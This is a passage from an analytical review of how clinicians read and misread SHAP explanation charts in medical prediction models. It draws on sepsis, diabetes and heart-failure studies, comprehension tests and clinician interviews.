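Clinicians write or co-write many of the papers that contain SHAP charts, so the wording of those papers is evidence of how they read the scores. Other clinicians also learn how to read the scores from these papers. Sarpong and Commey call causal misreading "pervasive" and list three claims that they say have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for "the underlying phenomenon".

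Only the claim that a feature caused the prediction is defensible, and only if "caused" refers to the numbers entered into the model. A reader who takes the score as the effect of one more unit would read lactate's 15 points in the two-finding example as 15 points for every extra mmol/L. Sarpong and Commey name no papers and give no counts, and their survey isn't limited to medicine, so we can't tell from their list how often medical papers make these claims.

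*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis in intensive care. Sixty-four of the studies (85%) included some kind of explanation, most often SHAP and usually as a global ranking of features. Few linked the explanations to risk thresholds, treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour, although the review doesn't give a number. Only three evaluated their model prospectively. Authors therefore often have to suggest a clinical use for a ranking without data on what happens when someone uses it.

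The review did not count causal wording. Individual papers can show what the misreadings look like, but not how common they are, especially if the papers were chosen because they contain one. Wording also doesn't show how doctors treat patients, since a doctor who writes "target" in a discussion section may still follow treatment guidelines.

### Treatments as risk factors

Doctors use "risk factor" both for something that predicts an outcome and for something that causes it. In *Personalized sepsis mortality prediction*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 407 intensive-care patients with sepsis at a hospital in Huzhou, China. They built a bedside chart that uses seven features to predict death, then ranked the features with SHAP. Mechanical ventilation came first and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, came second. In the group used to build the chart, 79% of patients who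 died had been on a ventilator, compared with 29% of survivors. For vasopressors, the figures were 94% and 60%.

Weng and colleagues call both treatments "independent risk factors". This label comes from the regression, not from SHAP, and "independent" means only that the association remains after the regression adjusts for the other features. But they also write that SHAP gives insight into "potential intervention thresholds" and helps identify "modifiable risk factors". The SHAP results section contains a ranking and charts for two patients, but no intervention threshold.

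Doctors directly control only two features on the list, the ventilator and the vasopressor. The others are age, abdominal infection, a severity score, the white cell count and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. Taken literally, the advice to modify the top risk factors would mean taking patients off ventilators, which Weng and colleagues don't recommend. They describe both treatments as signs of severe illness and cite studies that link starting either one early to better outcomes. Their data support using the need for a ventilator to recognize patients who are likely to die, but don't show what doctors should change.

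The same authors read another score correctly. Abdominal infection lowered the predicted risk, and they explain that infections elsewhere, particularly in the lungs, may be deadlier. They interpret the score as a comparison with other sepsis patients, rather than as a sign that abdominal infection is protective.

### Cut-offs taken from SHAP plots

In *Prediction and risk assessment of sepsis-associated encephalopathy in ICU*, Lu, Kang and colleagues (2022) used the records of 8,935 patients to predict encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that can accompany sepsis. They plotted each measurement against its SHAP score, treated points above zero as high risk, and derived "cut-off points" from the plots, which they describe as the critical values of important indicators. The abstract lists these cut-offs, which look like clinical thresholds, without warning that they describe a model.

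The paper's table of patient characteristics makes it possible to compare some of the cut-offs with the averages:

| Measurement | Cut-off from the SHAP plot | Average without encephalopathy | Average with encephalopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.37 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 138.5 | 138.3 | 139.4 |
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| Age (years) | 72 | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 101 | 104.6 | 106.0 |

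The cut-offs for pH and sodium are almost exactly the averages, which is where a score would cross zero in a linear model. Both are well inside the normal range, so a doctor who used them would be separating some healthy values from others. The cut-offs for age and chloride are further from the averages, which can happen when a model includes curved relationships and combinations of features.

Lu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against their own cut-offs. They trained six types of model on the same patients, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and report that the cut-offs were "very different" between types. A biological threshold wouldn't depend on the type of model. The cut-offs varied little when they retrained their best model on different parts of the data, but this shows only that the model is stable.

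Lu and colleagues also asked six neurosurgeons and intensive-care physicians to score the model's cut-offs for six of the measurements. The scores ranged from 7 to 9 out of 10, which the authors took as support for the model. However, the physicians scored the model's cut-offs before offering their own, so they may have been influenced by them. Nobody tested whether patients did better when doctors acted on the cut-offs. The plots show only that one model's output for these patients tended to move from below its baseline to above it near the listed values.

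### A promised effect of lowering cholesterol

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes software for building and monitoring heart-disease models. Besides SHAP charts, the software produces counterfactual explanations, which state how the prediction would differ if an input were different. The methods section gives the example that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL "would reduce predicted risk", which is a statement about the model.

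The example statement for the ten clinicians who tried out the explanations was "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". This version omits the word "predicted", which makes it a claim about an effect on the patient. The clinicians rated this type of explanation 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and one said it made it possible to tell a patient what to change.

The sentence has the direction right, since trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs show that treatment can prevent heart disease. But the model learned from records of people who had different cholesterol levels, not from those trials. The 15% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean a share of the risk, which would lower a 40% risk to 34%, or percentage points, which would lower it to 25%. The authors list technical rather than clinical affiliations, so the wording is little evidence of how clinicians write,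 but it shows how easily a correct description of a model can turn into medical advice.

A display can also suggest an action without making a causal claim. The dashboard in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* shows a predicted risk of death, the features that contributed most to it, and a suggestion such as "Prioritize ICU transfer" or "Reassess in 4 h". A reader could easily take the features as the reasons for the transfer, although they explain only the prediction.

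### Disclaimers, and whether authors keep to them

Some recent papers state that SHAP scores aren't causal. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, write that the scores don't imply causation or the size of a clinical effect. They studied 233 patients after weight-loss surgery, 147 of whom were in remission from diabetes. Weight regained since the operation had the highest average score.

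Algeffari and colleagues then write that the relevance of such features is "to be a target for post-operative interventions". They also call eating habits an "actionable target" and suggest that treating them could greatly improve the chance of remission. Yet staff recorded diet, weight and remission at a single point in time, and the authors acknowledge that they can't tell whether the eating patterns caused remission or resulted from it. Helping patients keep weight off may well be good advice, but the SHAP ranking doesn't show that it is.

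The model gave one patient a probability of 0.240 against a baseline of 0.385, which the authors read as a low chance of remission. They attribute it to eating one meal and four snacks a day, regaining weight and "persisting hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). But the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 5.5%, and the paper's definition of remission requires a value below 6.5%. The authors therefore appear to have inferred high blood sugar from the direction of the bar.

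They may even have read the chart backwards. The baseline of 0.385 is close to the 37% of patients who were not in remission, not the 63% who were. If the model's output was the probability of *not* being in remission, every sign is reversed, and the normal HbA1c counted in the patient's favour, as a doctor would expect. But the patient's youth and lack of diabetes tablets had small positive scores, which fit the authors' reading better.

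Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, are more consistent. They trained separate models to recognize sepsis in 27 groups of patients with other illnesses, such as dementia or heart failure. They state in the captions of all ten SHAP figures that larger values do not imply causality, and they warn in the text against reading the direction of a score as a change in biological risk. In the conclusion, they describe the explanations as "hypothesis-generating" and don't recommend treating any of the features.

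The contrast suggests that a disclaimer alone doesn't prevent a causal reading. Algeffari and colleagues wanted to say something useful about care after surgery, and the ranking was an obvious source. Wu and colleagues had already found, in an audit of their code, that their study couldn't support claims about early prediction, which may have made them more cautious about their other claims.

### Why agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence

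Authors often treat a sensible-looking ranking as a test the model has passed. Algeffari and colleagues call this the main benefit of their SHAP analysis. They argue that a model relying on spurious features would be unreliable whatever its AUC, which is a good reason to investigate strange scores. Researchers found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data this way, but the absence of strange scores is much less informative.

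A plausible ranking is evidence that a model is sound only to the extent that faulty models are less likely than sound ones to produce one. Suppose 95% of sound models and 85% of faulty ones give a plausible ranking. If a model initially seems equally likely to be sound or faulty, a plausible ranking raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

Faulty models are likely to look plausible because researchers usually choose inputs that doctors already consider relevant. Lu and colleagues started with 56 features, including vital signs, blood tests and severity scores, and almost any ten of them would have made a sensible list of important features.

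Medical knowledge can also make opposite results seem plausible. In Weng and colleagues' regression, the odds of death fall by about 5% for each extra unit of white cells, and they explain in the discussion why a low count is dangerous. But when they describe a patient who died, they say a high count raised the predicted risk. Both statements sound reasonable because very low and very high counts can each accompany severe sepsis. A reader who checks only for plausibility would accept either one and miss the conflict.

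Errors in the data can produce plausible scores too. Wu and colleagues found that their records might include measurements taken after the admission when the patient was diagnosed with sepsis. Their models relied on creatinine (a marker of kidney function), clotting tests and blood pH, among others. Sepsis can damage the kidneys and disturb clotting, so a model that only detected sepsis already under way would probably rely on the same tests. The error is harder to notice when these features closely match a textbook description of sepsis.

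Agreement between papers about which features matter most is weaker evidence than it seems. Mazza and colleagues list age, lactate and markers of organ failure among the features that the studies highlighted most often, but 69 of their 75 studies used some version of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at one hospital in Boston. Many of the rankings therefore come from overlapping groups of patients and reflect how that hospital tests and treats them.

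*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* applies the plausibility test even to wrong predictions. The model classified 42 patients who survived as likely to die. These patients often had raised markers of inflammation, which received high scores. The paper describes this as "validating the model's rationale" and suggests that timely treatment may have saved the patients. That could be true of some, but any false alarm about a treated patient could be explained the same way.

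## Tests of whether readers understand the scores

A comprehension test measures understanding more directly than the wording of a paper does, because a paper's authors may have understood a chart better or worse than their description suggests. In a test, researchers show people a chart, ask questions that have right answers and count the mistakes.

Two of these tests seem to conflict. Watson and colleagues report that 30 clinicians read SHAP values correctly 98% of the time. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 members of the public, and only about one in five recognised that a feature-importance chart couldn't support a particular claim.

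### What a chart states and what it leaves open

Xuan and colleagues distinguish stated information, which a reader can get from the explanation alone, from unspecified information, which a reader may infer although the explanation doesn't settle it. For example, a bar chart of importance scores shows the length of each bar but usually leaves unspecified how the prediction would change if the measurement changed.

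The two-finding example shows how much a chart can leave unclear. The first model in this table is from that example, and the second simply adds 20 points for low blood pressure and 15 for raised lactate.

| Patient's findings | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Low blood pressure only | 15% | 25% |
| Raised lactate only | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

For a patient with both findings, SHAP gives blood pressure 20 points and lactate 15 under either model, so the two charts are identical. A reader who concludes that blood pressure contributed more than lactate is right about both models. A reader who concludes that entering a normal blood pressure would lower the prediction to 20% is right about the second model but wrong about the first, which would predict 10%. Studying the charts more carefully wouldn't prevent this mistake, because they don't show how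 the prediction would change if a different blood pressure were entered.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists what ten types of explanation do and don't specify. According to the list, neither a chart of local scores nor a chart of global scores shows how features interact. The local chart also doesn't show how important a feature is across all patients, and the global chart doesn't show how important it is for one patient.

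In their example of a misreading, a person sees that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted risk of heart attack and decides that lowering cholesterol would be enough. They blame the mistake on overlooked interactions between features. But even a chart of every interaction would describe only the model, not the effect of treatment. The list doesn't mention baselines, clinical thresholds or causal effects on the patient, although clinicians probably need these most.

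### Clinicians reading the Sepsis ImmunoScore

Watson and colleagues tested 15 nurses and 15 "providers", which in American hospitals usually means doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each person completed eight assessments based on real patients' results, and saw the Sepsis ImmunoScore screen with and without SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments. In all 240, they said the values helped them understand how the algorithm had produced its result, and all 30 people preferred the screen with SHAP values.

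The confidence interval for the 98% is 95% to 99%, about what 240 answers from 240 different people would give. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Five clinicians may have made one mistake each, or one clinician may have misread five cases out of eight. Even so, almost all the clinicians could do what the test required.

How much this shows depends on the questions, which the abstract doesn't give. It also doesn't describe any instruction the clinicians received first. Clinicians could answer some possible questions just by reading the screen. For example, anyone who reads the heading "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" in the FDA's sample result can say which direction the respiratory rate moved the score. A clinician who wrongly believes that fast breathing causes sepsis would give the same correct answer.

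A question about the white cell count would be harder. The sample report in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* shows measurements outside the normal range in red, with an arrow for high or low. If a screen combined these markings with the bars in the FDA's sample, the slightly high white cell count could appear as a red number with an upward arrow beside a green bar. To explain that combination, a clinician would need to understand that the number is compared with healthy people and the bar with other patients who may have an infection.

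The test also has close ties to Prenosis, the device's maker. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, published four months later, lists Prenosis as the affiliation of Watson and three co-authors of the test, Bhargava, López-Espina and Schmalz. Companies often run usability tests of their own devices, and the FDA had asked for evidence that users could interpret this one. But a company benefits from a high score, and small changes in the questions can make such a test easy or hard. The later paper calls the interpretability of the SHAP values "separately validated", although Watson led both papers.

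### What members of the public inferred from a bar chart

Xuan and colleagues recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 200 participants, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. All the participants read about a home health service that uses seven measurements, including glucose, insulin, age and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. The researchers had trained both models on real diabetes records.

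Everyone saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and a different patient:

- a bar chart of global feature importance;
- a "decision surface", which shows how the prediction for one patient changes when two measurements vary;
- a counterfactual explanation;
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

The bars in the importance chart did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. For the logistic regression, their lengths were the absolute values of the model's coefficients, scaled to add up to 1.

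Participants judged two statements about each explanation and could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". For the importance chart, one statement was about something the chart showed directly, such as whether glucose was the most important feature, and 68% judged it correctly. In the logistic regression group, the other statement was that "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk of having Diabetes". The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart's bars had no sign and so didn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the prediction. The decision tree group judged a similar statement about BMI and age.

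Xuan and colleagues plot the accuracy for this second type of statement without printing the number, but it follows from their significance tests. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the people who got one statement right and the other wrong. If *b* people got only the stated item right and *c* people got only the unspecified one right, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

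The paper reports test statistics of 39.06 for the logistic regression group and 35.53 for the decision tree group. Each equals (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of people who judged only the stated item correctly and *c* is the number who were right only about the other item, which they couldn't judge. The only numbers of people that fit are 50²/64 and 45²/57. (The paper mentions a continuity correction, a small adjustment to the formula, but no whole numbers of people would give 39.06 with it.) Across both groups, *b* is 108 and *c* is 13, so 95 more people were right about the stated item than about the other one. About 135 people judged the stated item correctly, so about 40 of the 200, or 20%, recognised that they couldn't judge the other one.

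The same figures show how the two skills are related. The 27 and 52 in this table could each be off by one because the paper gives only a rounded figure, 68%.

| | Recognised the unspecified item | Did not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the stated item correctly | 27 | 108 |
| Judged the stated item wrongly | 13 | 52 |

In both rows, 20% recognised the unspecified item, so people who could read the bars were no better than the others at recognising what the bars did not show. Xuan and colleagues also found that, across all four explanations, people's scores on the stated items made no significant difference to their scores on the unspecified ones.

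The 20% probably overstates how badly people misread the chart. Someone picking from the three answers at random would have been right a third of the time. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. Many people may dislike an answer that sounds like "I don't know", whatever the chart looks like.

Others may have relied on the common knowledge that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, which a model trained on diabetes records may well have learned too. They could be right about the model and still be wrong to think the chart had shown it.

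Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they understood the chart's limits. For the importance chart, participants who got the unspecified item wrong were significantly more confident than those who got it right, but on the stated item, those who answered correctly were more confident. The difference on the unspecified item is hard to interpret, since people who answer "cannot infer" may report low confidence because they feel they don't know the answer.

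Xuan and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that explanations that are easier to understand are more misleading. On the stated items, participants scored 85% with the decision surface, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual explanation and 50% with the full model. On the unspecified items, they scored highest with the counterfactual explanation, at 39%. But they did not score significantly worse with the importance chart than with the full model, which they found much harder to read. The items also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder than others.

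### How both results can be right

A clinician can correctly identify the feature with the largest score and still misread the chart as showing that changing that feature would help the patient. A test that asks only about the scores' direction and size wouldn't detect this mistake. If Watson and colleagues asked mainly about those, their 98% is compatible with any level of understanding of the chart's limits, including the 20% that Xuan and colleagues found.

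The displays also differed, because the Sepsis ImmunoScore separates features that raised the score from those that lowered it, while members of the public saw unsigned bars. They might have made fewer mistakes if the chart had shown whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. But a signed local score wouldn't have shown whether the statement about BMI and insulin was true. As in Kumar and colleagues' example of a curved model, a positive score for BMI wouldn't mean that a higher BMI would raise the prediction further.

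The clinicians also had more practice, making eight assessments of one product. The public saw each kind of explanation only once and spent about 13 minutes on the whole study.

The public's results don't directly show how clinicians would do. Xuan and colleagues chose people without medical or technical expertise because they were studying a service for patients at home. Clinicians might do better, since they are used to tests that are informative about one thing and not another. But they might do worse on some questions, because their medical knowledge makes it easier to supply a direction or a mechanism that the chart doesn't show.

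The effect of education in the public sample doesn't settle this question. Each step up in education, for example from a bachelor's to a graduate degree, was associated with 0.17 more correct answers on the four unspecified items. A background in science or technology had no clear effect on those items.

### Earlier tests of intuition

The developers of SHAP tested whether its values matched people's intuition before anyone tested whether people understood the charts. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP values with the explanations people gave for simple models. Lundberg, Erion and Lee later ran the fever-and-cough test, in which people who could see the whole model divided the credit among its inputs.

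A clinician has the opposite task of inferring something about the model from the scores. The intuition tests can't measure whether people can do this, and nobody could do it for the two models with identical charts.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who build models and might be expected to read the charts well. It found that they trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Technical training evidently isn't enough to prevent misreading, which makes the clinicians' 98% more surprising unless the questions were easy or the clinicians had good instructions.

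Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to feel they understand something far better than they do. According to Xuan and colleagues, people who saw explanations of individual predictions drew conclusions about the whole model and overestimated how much they had learned. A clinician who sees a long lactate bar for several patients could make this mistake by deciding that the model always relies heavily on lactate.

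Xuan and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake, in which people use a global chart to draw conclusions about individuals. For example, a clinician who reads a journal article that ranks age first across thousands of patients may assume that age is also the main reason for the next patient's prediction, even if that patient's age is close to the average and has a score near zero.

### When readers rate their own understanding

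Many studies ask people whether they understand an explanation instead of testing whether they do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, selected from 274 healthcare papers, in which people evaluated explanations from working medical AI models. The excluded papers included 84 that had no evaluation with users and another 39 that hadn't evaluated the explanation itself.

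Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers define and measure these differently. A claim that an explanation "improved understanding" may therefore rest on either a test with right answers or a questionnaire.

In their study of diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery, Algeffari and colleagues asked five clinicians from one institution to rate the SHAP explanations on a seven-item questionnaire. Average ratings ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The clinicians generally found the explanations understandable and potentially useful for planning care. Algeffari and colleagues rightly caution that the panel was small and that the ratings aren't evidence of clinical benefit.

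The ratings don't show that clinicians read the explanations correctly either. A clinician could rate the paper's explanation of one patient's prediction as very clear without noticing that it mentions high blood sugar when the patient's HbA1c is normal. Asking "Does this patient have high blood sugar?" would be more likely to reveal the conflict.

People's ratings of their own understanding can be too low or too high. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues (2019) in which showing people how a university admissions algorithm worked improved their results on a test of understanding, but didn't make them feel they understood it better. In Xuan and colleagues' own study, participants rated the importance chart almost 1.8 points easier to understand than the full model on a seven-point scale. Their ratings reflected how easily they could read the bars, but about 80% of them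 missed what the chart left out.

The 240 favourable answers in Watson and colleagues' study have the same weakness, because people who overestimate what a chart has taught them would also say that it improved their understanding. Still, the clinicians may well have learned which measurements mattered to the algorithm, and their unanimous preference is good evidence that they would want the scores on the screen.

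### Questions about causes and cut-offs

Even the statement about BMI and insulin concerned the *predicted* risk of diabetes. It tested whether people understood what the chart showed about the model, not whether they mistook this for a fact about the patient. The 80% error rate therefore does not show that 80% believed in a causal effect. Some of them might have answered differently if the question had been about losing weight to avoid diabetes.

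A test for clinicians could include both kinds of question. These examples use the FDA's sample result for the Sepsis ImmunoScore:

| Statement | Correct answer | Misreading it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| The respiratory rate raised this patient's score. | True | None, since the screen states it |
| Entering a normal respiratory rate would lower the score by the length of its bar. | Cannot infer | Treating a score as the effect of changing one input |
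| Slowing the patient's breathing would make sepsis less likely. | Cannot infer | Treating a score as a causal effect |
| Doctors should start treatment at the procalcitonin level where the bar turns red. | Cannot infer | Treating a change of sign as a clinical threshold |
| The green bar shows that the white cell count is normal. | False | Confusing the baseline with the normal range |

Clinicians would know from their training that slowing a patient's breathing doesn't treat an infection, so they might reject the third statement without understanding the chart. A statement about an unfamiliar blood marker would test their understanding better, because clinicians couldn't rely on medical knowledge to judge it.

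Researchers could also ask some participants whether a plausible statement is true, such as "A higher BMI raises the predicted risk of diabetes", and ask others about the opposite statement. Neither group can tell from an unsigned importance chart. If most people in the first group answer "true" and most in the second answer "false", they are probably using medical knowledge to infer the direction. Doing so would give the wrong answer for the pneumonia model, in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

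## Interviews and think-aloud studies with clinicians

Interviews and think-aloud studies can show how a clinician came to misread a score, which a count of wrong answers on a comprehension test seldom does. An interviewer can ask clinicians what a bar on a chart means to them and what they would do next. In a think-aloud study, clinicians voice their thoughts while they work through a case, so researchers can hear a misreading as it happens. But both methods usually rely on a few volunteers, who may make different decisions on a ward than they do for a case on a screen.

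### A popular chart with unclear numbers

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned early-warning system. The system would use seven blood measurements to predict decompensation, a rapid worsening of heart failure. The measurements include haemoglobin, sodium and NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain. Eight of the 15 clinicians had never used AI at work.

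Every participant saw three explanations of the same prediction for one real patient. The first was a SHAP bar chart. The second was a table of counterfactual explanations, with three sets of altered measurements and the risk the model would predict for each. The third, from a method called Anchors, was a rule that the model predicts a risk between 67% and 100% when two measurements are both within given limits.

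Haas and colleagues report some of the rankings directly, and the others follow from the average ranks:

| Explanation | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Clinicians who found it unclear in some way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 12 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Counterfactual table | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Two-measurement rule | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Participants clearly preferred the SHAP chart, but it also confused the most people. Fourteen participants said it improved their understanding of the prediction, and many liked the bars and colours, which they could take in at a glance. But several didn't understand the axis labels or units at first, and one cardiologist said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. The interviewers had already introduced each explanation briefly, and a little more help cleared up the confusion.

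Few of the clinicians asked for details about SHAP values, and Haas and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians may not need much technical instruction. However, a clinician who misread a bar without noticing would have no reason to ask about it. The interviews included no questions with right answers, so the 14 who felt they understood the prediction better may include some who misunderstood the chart.

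The clinicians could easily have missed the baseline. Of the 173 sets of measurements in the model's data, 95 (55%) came from patients with decompensation. If the software used these data as its reference, as is usual, the bars started from a risk of about 55%. As with the Sepsis ImmunoScore, bars that cancelled out therefore wouldn't mean a low risk. In the remarks that Haas and colleagues quote, no clinician mentions this starting point.

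Other clinicians have preferred SHAP charts too. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, psychology and surgery. The clinicians tended to prefer feature-importance scores to counterfactuals and weighted rules, although two said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found the same preference among ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Two of these doctors thought aloud as they worked, and each averaged 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, compared with more than 30 on a decision tree for the same patient.

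The Dutch clinicians had received an information sheet explaining how to read the charts, and the Italian doctors had watched a training video. The results show that clinicians like SHAP charts after some coaching, but they don't show whether clinicians can read the charts unaided. Preferences varied by specialty. The Italian infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of their assessments, and the emergency doctors in 44%. One emergency doctor liked the decision tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

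### Looking for something to treat

Haas and colleagues asked how clinicians would use each explanation in patient care. Four said the SHAP chart could help them decide on treatment. One cardiologist said they would "factor this into medication dosing" and look into possible anaemia or iron deficiency. Checking for anaemia is reasonable, since a low haemoglobin needs an explanation whatever the model predicts. Using the chart for dosing is riskier, because a bar doesn't show how the patient would respond to a higher dose.

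Dosing from this chart is especially doubtful because of how the researchers defined decompensation. They took cases from medical records and confirmed that each patient had received furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. The model therefore learned partly to recognise patients whom doctors had chosen to treat. A long bar may mark a test result that often leads doctors to give furosemide, but that doesn't show what dose is right.

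A single remark can't show how many cardiologists would use a SHAP chart this way. The question also invited them to think of a use, and this cardiologist may only have meant that the chart would draw attention to measurements that matter for dosing anyway. But a clinician might understandably read the chart as a guide to treatment, because doctors look at blood results mainly to find out what is wrong and what they can do about it, and a chart that ranks the results seems to show where to start. Mazza and colleagues warn that in sepsis, a prominent feature such as the vasopressor dose may instead reflect how ill the patient is or how doctors have already responded.

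The clinicians talked more about treatment when discussing the counterfactual table, and they also gave more warnings. Six thought it could help them choose a treatment, and one said it showed which "therapeutic paths" to pursue. But another cardiologist feared that a row with a higher haemoglobin and a lower risk might prompt someone to give a needless blood transfusion. A transfusion adds fluid to the circulation, which can be dangerous when the heart is already failing. The cardiologist also objected to a sodium level of 155, which is dangerously high.

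Clinicians also disagreed about NT-proBNP. One cardiologist called it "the key driver" of the risk and found it logical that the risk would fall if the level fell. The internist objected that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. Removing it from the blood wouldn't relieve the strain on the heart. "Driver" may have been shorthand for a good predictor, but a colleague could easily take it to mean a cause.

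Haas and colleagues report no comparable warnings about the SHAP chart, but that doesn't make the chart safer. A counterfactual specifies a change, such as a higher haemoglobin, and an experienced doctor can see at once that forcing this change would be a mistake. A SHAP bar for haemoglobin may suggest the same treatment to a reader without specifying a change that anyone could object to.

### A chart that explained the wrong step

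*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example of clinicians looking in a SHAP chart for a reason for treatment. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients with sepsis, whose data came from real hospital records. They decided about the first patient unaided. For the other three, they saw advice on intravenous fluids and vasopressors from a model called the AI Clinician, and for one of these patients the advice came with a SHAP chart.

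The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups based on similar vital signs and test results. It then uses past records to estimate which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gave patients in each group the best chance of survival. The SHAP chart showed the five features that most influenced which group the patient was placed in, but not why the model recommended one treatment over another for that group.

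Suppose a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, helps place a patient in a group that did best with fluids. The model recommends fluids, and the chart shows the urea nitrogen. If the group had done best with vasopressors, the model would have recommended them instead, but the chart would have been the same.

At least two clinicians tried to find a reason for the treatment in this chart. One couldn't see why low urea nitrogen should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice. That decision may have been right, but the chart couldn't have justified the advice even if it was excellent. Another had assumed that the model relied on central venous pressure, a measurement taken near the heart, and was surprised to find urea nitrogen on the chart instead. This clinician described spending extra mental effort guessing where the recommendations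 came from.

Even so, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than when they saw only text, and they said it gave them more confidence in their own decisions. Practice may explain part of the difference, since everyone saw the text-only version first and the chart next. But the ratings suggest that an explanation can make advice seem better supported without giving any reason for the advice.

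### Taking only part of the advice

The higher ratings hardly affected what the clinicians chose. They made the same choice as the model in 8 of 24 cases (33%) without advice, and in roughly 10 of 24 (about 42%) with advice, whichever display they saw.

Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns in what the clinicians said. Seven clinicians ignored the advice and kept to their own assessment. Three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending largely on how sure they already were. Two let the model influence every decision in some way. Twelve, the largest group, "negotiated" by taking some parts of the advice and changing or postponing others.

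The negotiators accepted the advice on either fluids or vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. For example, one planned to start vasopressors as the model recommended, then noticed that the patient hadn't received any fluids and decided to give some as well. Others accepted the type of treatment but rejected the dose, or waited to see whether fluids worked before starting a vasopressor.

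This caution could protect patients when a clinician misreads a score. Eleven clinicians mentioned bedside checks they would make, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. They couldn't make these checks in the study, so a real decision might depend less on the chart. The researchers also chose cases in which the model's advice differed from common practice, which probably made clinicians more resistant than they would be to routine advice.

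But selective use works well only if clinicians understand which part of the advice each piece of evidence supports. The SHAP chart could help them judge whether the model had grouped the patient sensibly, but not choose between fluids and vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a second display better suited to that choice, a chart of five possible treatments that showed the model's estimate for each and how often doctors had used it.

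### Normal ranges, trends and cut-offs

Clinicians usually compare a test result with the normal range or with the same patient's earlier results, but a SHAP chart uses neither. One heart-failure nurse told Haas and colleagues that the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. A cardiologist wanted to see whether values were rising steeply, and another said that a change from the patient's starting value was more useful than the predicted risk alone.

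Suppose a woman with heart failure has a haemoglobin of 11 g/dL, and a linear model uses other heart-failure patients as its reference:

| Compared with | Reference value (g/dL) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | about 12 to 16 | Low |
| Her own result last month | 13 | Falling |
| The average patient in the model's data | 11 | SHAP score of 0 |

A doctor who sees no bar for haemoglobin might conclude that the result is normal or hasn't changed, when it is low and falling. Printing the normal range beside the chart would show that the result is low, but it might lead readers to think that the bars measure how far each result is from normal.

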